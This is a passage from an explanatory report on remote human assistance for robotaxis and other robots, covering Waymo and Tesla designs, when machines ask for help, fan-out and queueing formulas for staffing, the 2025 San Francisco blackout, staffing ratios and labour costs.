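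The same division works for a humanoid robot. In 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of a contest for disaster robots. During the indoor tasks, the organisers cut the fast data link for up to 30 seconds at a time, so no operator could have kept a robot upright remotely. *Director* (Marion, Fallon and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team from MIT guided its Atlas humanoid. To turn a valve, an operator fitted a computer model of the valve to the robot's sensor data. Software then planned how the whole body should move to reach the valve and displayed the plan for the operator to approve or change. An onboard controller handled balance during the movement. The operator's request could also fail if the planner found no movement that met its constraints.

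The Atlas stood still until an operator approved the next step. That works for a robot in front of a valve, but a car in moving traffic often can't wait, and robotaxi companies have mostly built systems that keep driving without approval.

### A Waymo request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a robotaxi approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. It compares the car's request for human help to "phone-a-friend", the quiz-show lifeline. Waymo provided much of the detail in its February 2026 reply to Markey.

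The car's software sends the remote staff a question about which lane the cones close. It may send one as a precaution even when it could confidently proceed. The question goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request. Some types are much simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the scene developed.

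Meanwhile the software still controls the car and keeps trying to resolve the request. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Otherwise the agent's advice arrives within seconds, on average. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. For example, Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, but an agent can guide one onto a driveway to let a truck past.

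The software checks the remote agent's advice against what the sensors detect. In one Waymo video, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, and the agent proposes a way back onto the road. The delay was right, and it is a good argument for letting the car overrule the agent, whose view of the road lagged slightly behind the car's.

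If the car starts to follow the advice, the agent returns to the pool to await another request. Shi and colleagues argue that an assistant should instead watch until the manoeuvre is over. Waymo would presumably reply that the car's own system monitors the manoeuvre.

A car may stop despite remote advice, and if it cannot get going again, roadside staff have to come and drive it away, which can take too long in an emergency. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, Axios reported.

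It is hard to know how much the agents matter overall, because Waymo treats the frequency of requests, and the proportion that change a car's plan, as trade secrets. The software resolves the "vast majority" of requests alone, which could mean that the cars seldom need people or that the software sends requests very early. The rest may include most of the dangerous situations. Motional disclosed a little more. Help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. But those are shares of the total, so they show that the mix of problems changed, not that the cars needed less help.

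### Tesla's 10 mph and Waymo's 2 mph

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. They can also drive it, which Tesla called a last resort in its March 2026 reply. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less (elsewhere in the reply, only from a standstill) and can then drive no faster than 10 mph. The software must also grant access, after checking the quality of the connection and the condition of the car.

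Tesla says remote driving lets an operator promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field staff. The Austin ambulance case shows why that might be useful. But the operator then faces all the problems of remote driving, and Tesla robotaxis have crashed under remote control. A speed cap reduces the harm from mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

Waymo's 2 mph function, which its staff had used only in training as of February 2026, comes closest to this. When a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, the function moves it onto the shoulder with the steering at fixed angles. At 2 mph a car needs about 11 seconds to cover 10 metres, compared with a little over 2 seconds at 10 mph. The extra seconds add risk on a freeway, though probably less than leaving the car where it is.

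Waymo accepts that a car may sometimes sit in the wrong place until someone arrives, while Tesla accepts that a remote driver with a delayed view may sometimes drive the car badly. Waymo's choice seems better when the stranded car is only an inconvenience, and worse when it is blocking an ambulance.

### When no question reaches a person

In all these methods, the machine's software usually decides when to involve a person. This is a weakness because even alert, well-trained remote staff can't influence a situation they never hear about. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it should ask a human for help. For instance, two companies' cars have driven into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings did not look enough like anything in their training data.

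Part of the difficulty is how the software represents uncertainty. A typical image classifier gives each category it has learned a score, and the scores add up to one. Even an object unlike anything in its training data may get a high score in one category. Engineers can compare the outputs of several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a warning, but networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

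*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offers a more rigorous method for deciding when a robot should ask a person. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model scores the possible next actions, and the robot discards any that score below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold beforehand by running the model on practice scenarios with known right answers and finding a score that keeps the right action in, for example, 85% of cases. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person which one to take.

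The method mathematically guarantees that the right action will be on the shortlist at least 85% of the time, provided that new situations come from the same distribution as the practice ones. That assumption fails when something really unfamiliar turns up. Even when it holds, the right action can be missing in up to 15% of cases. If the only action left on the shortlist is a wrong one, the robot carries it out without asking anyone.

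On public roads the required accuracy is much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a request for help costs $1 in staff time and delay, that a serious error costs $100,000, and that a person would always catch the error. The car should then ask for help whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 100,000. To follow that rule, the software would have to tell a 1-in-100,000 risk from a 1-in-1,000,000 risk in scenes it has rarely encountered. Koopman also worries that if a company tracks how often its cars ask for help and wants the number to fall, it will be under pressure to let them ask less often than they should.

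Too many requests for help can also cause problems. During a large power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent a "concentrated spike" of requests to remote staff about junctions with dead traffic lights, according to The Spokesman-Review. Some cars stood still for longer than usual while waiting for confirmation, and people posted pictures of them blocking intersections. But the cars had at least signalled that they needed help, so a person could provide it.

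Waymo's cars had a different problem on freeways in 2026. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, they drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the software had either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard.

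A car that hasn't recognised a construction zone won't request help with it. A car that has detected the zone but ranked another hazard higher may also register no uncertainty about that choice, so better estimates of uncertainty would not necessarily help. The filing mentions no request for help before any of the cars entered a zone, but this is weak evidence that none was sent. By 29 June Waymo had updated the software to recognise the zones better and slow down when the car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help after a car had entered, which is useful but doesn't prevent the mistake.

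The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but it had no permanent remedy when it recalled its 4,488 cars that month. The people who eventually kept the cars out of closed lanes were regulators and managers, who stopped all freeway driving after the cars had repeated the error many times.

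An automated vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a Waymo on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross and slow down without stopping. Waymo's second recall in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic and something then briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would remember that the officer was there and might wait, but the car may well have had no basis for treating its changed view of the scene as uncertain.

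A passenger in a Tesla robotaxi can also call a person for help, but this doesn't work when the car is empty. A company could require its cars to request help at every freeway closure, however confident the software is. This would catch some confident mistakes, but only in the kinds of places someone had thought of in advance, and only if the car or its map could identify them.

A car's request for help can also come too late. Koopman estimates that a remote person might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene, so the car has to make itself safe first, and it can get this wrong. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco and then, without waiting for remote help, dragged her along the road underneath it in a movement meant to improve safety after the crash.

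### Are the assistants drivers?

Koopman thinks that any remote assistance that involves the car moving should probably count as driving. The main example is a Waymo in San Francisco that entered a junction on red after its remote assistant told it the light was green. This led to a mishap involving a vehicle that had right of way, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman points out that the person who decides to enter a junction on red is normally the driver, so it is hard to describe the assistant's role as anything else.

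Waymo answers that the car can reject the advice. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025, and Waymo told Markey that the audit confirmed the programme followed an industry best practice that distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. The audit is some evidence that Waymo does what it describes. It can't show whether the distinction is the right one for safety, because an industry consortium produced the definition, which Aurora says it "led the charge" to create.

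Waymo describes an agent's advice as "just one additional input", and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a car's software can check a suggested path against its own sensors, while few cars check a pedal this way. But the check is limited by what the software can determine on its own, so it is weakest on the point for which the car requested help. It works for the cyclist in Waymo's video, whom the car could detect. If a car requests help because it cannot read a traffic light, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, although it may still detect crossing traffic and brake.

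One problem with Koopman's definition is that it would count anyone whose input can directly cause a crash as a driver. A passenger who tells a human driver that the road is clear can cause a crash, but we wouldn't call the passenger the driver. This comparison only partly supports Waymo's position, because the human driver can take the blame and a car cannot. The newsletter Changing Lanes takes a third position, that remote assistance is not a scandal, but companies have been too reluctant to talk about it and regulators too slow to plan for it as public infrastructure.

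The four-part test of human control separates questions that the argument over names runs together.

| Part of the test | Waymo agent answering a question | Tesla operator driving |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Live video, a 3D view and replay, but only after the car sends a request | Live video, with a delay that Tesla has not published |
| Time | Usually enough if the car has stopped | Probably enough at very low speed |
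| Authority | No, because the software can reject the advice | Largely, once the software grants access |
| The car does not proceed without the person | No, because the software resolves most requests itself | True of that manoeuvre, but not of the driving before it |

By this test, Waymo is right that its agents do not control the car. Koopman is also right, because people can contribute to a crash without being in control. Tesla's operators have much more control, but only for a few metres, and usually after the car's software has run into difficulty.

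The division of work matters most when something goes wrong. The assistant in San Francisco made a mistake and should be held accountable for it in some way. But Waymo's software chose the question and made the final decision to enter the junction. Koopman warns that blaming every crash on "semi-disposable remote assistants" is unlikely to make roads safer. An assistant who took all the blame in San Francisco would be close to the scapegoat that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe.

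## How many machines one person can handle

Because Waymo's agents return to a pool after each answer, one agent can serve many cars, as long as the cars seldom need help and rarely all need it at once. The number of machines per person affects more than cost, because each extra machine leaves the person less time to look at the others.

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle before their performance drops. It is easily confused with machines per operator, which is the number of machines in service divided by the number of remote operators on duty. A company can set this ratio well above or below the fan-out, and outsiders usually can't tell which it has done.

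### Neglect time and interaction time

The standard formula for fan-out comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. After a person instructs a robot, it works well for a while, then its performance declines as it meets an obstacle or drifts off course. The neglect time, NT, is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time, IT, is how long the person needs to get it working properly again.

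Each robot takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. The number of such fractions that fit into the whole of that time is

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a delivery robot runs for two minutes between problems, and each problem takes a person 30 seconds to solve. The robot needs 30 seconds of attention in every 150, so one person could handle five robots (a fan-out of five). If the robot could run for four minutes between problems, the fan-out would be nine. It would also be nine if the robot still ran for two minutes but the person could solve each problem in 15 seconds, so a better interface can increase fan-out as much as a better robot.

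Under direct control, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one. A remote driver can still serve several vehicles in a day if they spend part of it parked. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that a haulage company could manage with fewer remote drivers than trucks, because a driver could switch from an idle truck to one that was ready to leave. Trucks sometimes had to wait for a driver, and demand was uneven over the working day.

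Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, so a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A smarter robot may also be harder to instruct. If it accepts orders only as statements in formal logic, the time spent writing them could cancel out the benefit of its independence.

A more serious problem, for machines that can hurt people, is that neglect time is an average. A robotaxi might go two hours between problems on average and still have one ten seconds after the agent has turned to another car. This may not matter much if the car stops and signals for help. But if the agent is supposed to catch the car's mistakes by watching, they have only the second or two between a mistake and a crash to react, so one person can hardly watch more than one car in traffic, however rare the mistakes are.

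### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. In each of the main contests, eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots and 10 targets to find. The least capable robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around nearby obstacles. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at any moment.

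| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% blocked | 35% blocked, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The fan-out ranged from about one to nine, even though the controls were the same throughout. It also fell from 2.5 to 0.9 when Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the least capable robots, meaning that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A claim that "one person can handle ten robots" therefore means almost nothing without a description of the robots, the task and the place.

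Real robots would probably do worse, because the simulated ones could not crash and so people had less reason to check on them. Even so, Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured with no one watching overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. People often stepped in early because they could see a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get out of one.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. With several robots, the person has to choose which one to attend to and remember what it was doing. Only then can they solve its problem and give a command.

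### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that a person attends to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs anything. If the delivery robots in the earlier example wait an average of 30 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from five to three.

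In the experiment, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Once operators had selected a drone, they took an average of 82 seconds to solve its problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

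The 36% reduction occurred with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are very uncertain, but the result suggests that more on-screen advice doesn't necessarily let one person handle more drones.

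Switching between machines takes time, because the person must work out what is happening around the new one before they can help it. Cummings and Mitchell include this time in the interaction time. They could not measure it separately, since mouse clicks do not show when someone understands a scene. Working out the scene could be the largest part of the job. If Koopman is right that a chaotic street scene takes 45 seconds or a minute to understand, a question that takes five seconds to answer may occupy an agent for more than a minute.

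People also can't work well without pauses. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula assumes they are busy all the time. Applying the 70% limit would reduce the five delivery robots to three and a half, before accounting for any waiting.

### Robot arms and swarms

Experiments with other kinds of robot have produced very different numbers. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) estimated a fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, of 2.3 for a robot that could plan and 1.7 for one that could not, based on the share of the operator's attention each robot required.

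*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding several robots. The robots had to push objects aside on crowded surfaces, and the person occasionally suggested what to move. Guiding four robots at once, instead of one after another, cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded slightly less often. The software spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person, which is harmless when the robot is standing at a shelf.

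Robots that practise a task in a laboratory can need very little help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that a robot learning to handle a test tube needed 42 seconds of human intervention in 1,365 seconds of practice, and 21 seconds in 2,472 for a task with a disk. At those rates, ten robots would keep one operator busy 31% of the time with the test tubes and 8.5% with the disks. The basic formula would allow more than 30 robots per person for the test tube task and more than 100 for the disk task. But these figures are calculated from tests of a single robot, which didn't measure how often several robots would need help at once.

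An operator can also command a group instead of each robot separately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm project, cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots. One order to search a building can set many robots moving, so the operator spends very little time on each one. The operator controls the group's goal but has much less control over what any one robot does. Group commands also don't remove the mental load. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a swarm task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

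### A control room as a queue

Robotaxi companies can pool their agents instead of assigning each one a fixed group of cars. Whoever is free then takes the next request, as in a telephone call centre. Call centres plan staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which also works for remote assistance, at least on an ordinary day.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help once every two hours, and each request occupies an agent for an average of one minute, the fleet sends 500 requests an hour. That is 500 minutes of work, enough to keep 8.3 agents constantly busy. The fan-out formula gives almost the same answer, since (120 + 1) / 1 is 121 cars per person. Nine agents would be enough if the requests arrived at even intervals, but they don't, so some arrive when every agent is busy.

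Let *A* be the amount of work (8.3 here), *N* the number of agents and *S* the average length of a request. The probability that a request has to wait is

*P* = *X* / (*Y* + *X*)

where *X* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*), and *Y* is the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The average wait, counting the requests that do not wait at all, is *P* × *S* / (*N* − *A*).

| Agents on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests |
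|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 14 | 60% | 5% | 0.6 seconds |

Four extra agents cut the average wait by a factor of about 30, but that average includes requests answered immediately. With ten agents, the requests that do have to wait take an average of 36 seconds to reach someone. That may be tolerable for a car at the kerb, but it is a long time for one in the middle of a junction.

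Letting any agent help any car reduces waiting a great deal. If each of the ten agents could help only their own 100 cars, 83% of requests would wait, and the average wait would be five minutes.

Bigger pools are more efficient still. A fleet of 10,000 cars with the same habits would need only about 100 agents, not 140, to keep the share of waiting requests at 5%. The random ups and downs of a large fleet partly cancel out, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare agents, but this leaves it less protected against a sudden increase in requests. The 14 agents could keep up until requests rose by 68%, whereas the 100 could keep up only until they rose by 20%. A company that staffs a large fleet for ordinary days may therefore become more fragile as it grows, even though its usual response times stay excellent.

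If requests from the 1,000 cars triple, 25 arrive each minute, and a team of 14 can answer only 14 of them. The backlog then grows by 11 a minute, or by 15 with ten agents. In the formula it grows without limit, but in a real fleet it would level off, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. With 14 agents, about 440 cars would then be standing still at any time, each waiting about half an hour. With ten agents, about 600 would be standing still, each waiting about an hour.

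The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that their lengths vary randomly around one minute, and that any agent can take any request. The last assumption is not quite true for Waymo, which certifies its agents for particular types of request. The most doubtful assumption is that requests are independent, because a storm, a concert or a road closure can cause many cars to need help at once.

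Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied what happens when requests come in batches. In the system they considered, a car that expects trouble simulates several possible futures and sends each one to a different remote worker, so a single car creates a batch of tasks at once. They found that a shared remote centre could still be much more efficient than a safety driver in every car, but the number of workers has to grow with the size of the batches.

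The same mathematics applies when many cars meet the same problem. If the 500 hourly requests arrive independently, an average of 8.3 agents are needed at a given moment, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If they arrive in groups of 20, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 9.4. Staffing for two standard deviations above the average then requires about 27 agents instead of 14, for the same amount of work. Even if a company published its average request rate, that would not be enough to judge whether its control room had enough staff.

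An extreme case comes from Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. If every vehicle in the United States were automated and each needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in the Boston area alone at an average moment. If an emergency lockdown caused all of them to need a remote driver at once, the country would not have nearly enough. (The 397 hours is how often test drivers took over from Waymo's software in California in 2018, so it is not a measure of how often driverless cars ask for help today.)

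### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait at the junction for the reply.

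Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, and the cars operated for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal, and the agents fell behind. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

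Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since traffic was bad everywhere. It knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

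The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the software could usually handle them. Waymo had introduced the requests for confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this one, many cars requested confirmation at the same time, which can quickly overwhelm a control room. As a rough calculation, if all 829 cars had sent a request at once and 70 agents had done nothing but answer them, at one minute per car, the last car would have waited about 11 minutes. The waiting cars would also have held up the others.

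The delays also affected emergency services. A filing from San Francisco describes three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. It also describes long waits for emergency dispatchers who called for help with the cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

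Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. That seems right, although Waymo had little sign in the early afternoon of what was coming. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block roads that ambulances need.

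More agents alone might not have solved the problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and suggests that they could make delays compound. Some of the stranded cars were blocking other Waymo cars. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend a minute on a car that can't move until someone helps the one in front. A good control room would have to treat a jam as one problem involving several cars. Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

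Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests from its cars. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and makes them less likely to request confirmation there. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Both changes are sensible, and better than adding agents who would sit idle on most days. But the confirmation requests were one of the few cases in which Waymo's cars waited for a person's consent, so the company dealt with having too few people for its cars by letting the cars decide more often by themselves.

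### What Waymo's staffing figures leave open

In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. It had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Commentators quickly divided one number by another, and Human Progress took the result as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. The figures support several ratios:

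- There were 43 vehicles per agent on duty (3,000 / 70), counting the whole fleet, including vehicles that were parked, charging or under repair.
- The cars drove about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. Seventy agents around the clock make 11,760 agent-hours a week.
- There were at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including the time agents spent waiting for something to do.

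The figure of 43 cars per agent is probably the most misleading of these. The cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they average 15 to 20 mph while driving, only about 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. This is an estimate because Waymo did not publish the average speed, and the ratio must vary a lot between a Friday evening and a Tuesday before dawn.

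An intervention rate depends on how many requests the agents handle and how long each one takes, and none of the ratios measures either. If each request takes 30 seconds, the 1.8 minutes per ride could mean 3.5 requests per ride with agents who are always busy, or one request every two rides with agents who are busy only 14% of the time. A low number of agents does rule out continuous remote driving of the whole fleet, so Human Progress is right to reject the idea that the cars are simply remote-controlled, but the cars could still need help often.

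The companies could settle the matter, but all seven refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene. In its California filing, Waymo reasonably argued that when an agent helps a stopped car, only an expert review can establish whether the car needed the help. That difficulty is a weak reason to publish nothing. A useful disclosure would address it by separately counting the requests that cars send, the requests that people answer, and the answers that change what a car does. It would also include the longest waits, since those are what matter in a blackout.

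Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed more in 2023, when it was already in trouble with regulators. It told CNBC that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, in sessions that occurred every four to five miles, and that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At those rates, its agents would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, so the busiest shifts may have exceeded the 70% limit.

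Waymo's published staffing figures don't rule out the possibility that its cars request help as often as Cruise's did, every four to five miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have sent 800,000 to a million requests a week in February 2026. Seventy agents could just have handled that many if each request took no more than 40 to 50 seconds. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars request help so often, and it would be surprising after more than two years of progress.

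Newer figures cover the cars but not the agents. Stumpf (2026) reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that by October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and was providing more than half a million rides a week. It was reportedly planning for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo will presumably try to manage with fewer, because the software is improving and a larger pool of agents needs proportionally fewer spare people.

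### Comparing ratios across machines

Published figures for other machines count such different things that they are hard to rank.

Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis on the road, but have since loosened the rule. This was a legal minimum for staffing, so it is little evidence of how many cars one operator could have handled. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it aimed for 30 cars per remote assistant by the end of that year.

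Delivery robots from the start-up Kiwibot had a similar ratio to the old Chinese one, but for a different reason. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia each guided up to three robots, sending new waypoints every five to ten seconds. With such a short neglect time, three was probably close to the limit. Military drones were at the other extreme from today's robotaxis. When Cummings and Mitchell wrote in 2008, each aircraft needed several people to operate it, and having one person control several aircraft was still a plan.

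| Machines | Machines per person | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet, including parked cars, per agent on duty |
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 17 to 23 | Estimated cars on the move per agent on duty |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Driverless cars per agent; unclear whether parked cars are included |
| Pony.ai, target for end of 2025 | 30 | Cars per remote assistant; unclear whether parked cars are included |
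| Chinese robotaxis, former rule | about 3 | Cars on the road per operator, as a legal minimum of staff |
| Kiwibot delivery robots, 2019 | up to 3 | Robots one worker guided at the same time |
| US military drones, 2008 | less than 1 | Aircraft per person operating them |

Waymo's figure of 43 cars per agent is more than twice Cruise's, but the estimate for moving cars is about the same as Cruise's. Depending on what Cruise counted, Waymo's agents in 2026 may have had twice as many cars each or hardly any more. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the agents decide. A Kiwibot worker with three robots chose nearly every stretch of their routes, whereas a Waymo agent may never hear about most of the trips the cars complete.

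## What remote human labour costs

The number of machines per operator matters to a company mainly because it divides the wage bill. A rough model of the cost of keeping a person available to a machine for an hour is

cost per machine-hour = (*W* + *R*) / *M* + *C*

Here *W* is the full hourly cost of an operator, including benefits and payroll taxes, and *R* is the operator's share of control room costs, such as the desk, screens and supervisors. *M* is the number of machines per operator, and *C* is the hourly cost of connecting one machine. The table uses an illustrative $30 an hour for *W* and leaves out *R* and *C*.

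| Machines per operator | Labour per machine-hour | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | |
| 10 | $3.00 | $27.00 |
| 43 | $0.70 | $2.30 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| No operators | $0 | $0.30 |

Going from one machine per operator to ten saves 90% of the labour cost, and removing the last operators saves 1%. The row for 43 machines per operator uses Waymo's ratio, which includes parked cars. For each moving car, labour would cost roughly $1.30 to $1.80 an hour, or about 9 cents a mile or 88 cents a ride.

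Thirty dollars an hour is a reasonable guess for the cost of a remote operator in the United States. In its job advert *Vehicle Driver*, Vay, a Berlin company that delivers rental cars by remote driving, offered drivers in Las Vegas $18 an hour during training and up to $25 after certification, with health insurance, paid holidays and a safety bonus. If benefits and taxes add 30%, a driver on the top rate costs $32.50 an hour. *It Costs $26.5 Million a Year to Train a Humanoid Robot's Brain* (2026), a post on the blog Live in the Future, lists advertised wages of $22 to $35 an hour for operators of humanoid robots.

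Round-the-clock staffing and idle time can matter more than the wage. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Waymo's 70 agents on duty therefore imply a workforce of about 300 or more. If a company pays a remote driver $30 an hour for eight hours but has only five hours of driving to do, each hour of driving costs $48.

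The connection cost per car doesn't fall as each operator handles more cars. A car that streams video continuously at 10 megabits per second sends 4.5 gigabytes an hour. At an assumed $1 a gigabyte, that is $4.50 an hour, over six times the labour cost per car when one operator handles 43 cars. A company can avoid most of this connection cost by sending full video only when a car requests help.

Savings on labour also have to cover the cost of the software that makes them possible. If going from one machine per operator to ten adds $100 million a year in engineering costs, the company breaks even at 3.7 million machine-hours a year, or about 1,300 machines working eight hours a day. If going from 43 machines per operator to 100 costs the same, the company needs about 86,000 machines to break even. A company with a small fleet may therefore keep its operators for a long time because replacing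 them would cost more.

At $30 an hour and 43 cars per agent, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about $122 million of remote labour a year. That is large enough that a company might want to cut it, but it would still be a small part of the cost of each ride, so wages alone are a weak reason to remove the last operators. A stronger reason is probably that cars can block a junction while they wait for an operator to answer.

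### How one operator per machine can pay

With one operator per machine, a company pays for as many hours of work as it would on site, and it must also buy the remote controls. It can still save money if the operator wastes less time. Someone who delivers a rental car in person has to get back afterwards. If the delivery takes 10 minutes and the return trip 15, the company pays for 25 minutes to get 10 minutes of driving. A remote driver can switch to another car as soon as the first one stops. The driver can also take a car directly from one customer to the next, so that nobody has to park it, as heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* describes.

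A company may also need the operator for only part of the job. The American firm Kodiak uses Vay's remote driving to get its autonomous trucks into and out of customers' sites, and to handle low-speed situations such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. If a ten-hour run needs 20 minutes of remote driving at each end, the remote labour costs $20 at the illustrative rate of $30 an hour, compared with $300 for a driver in the cab.

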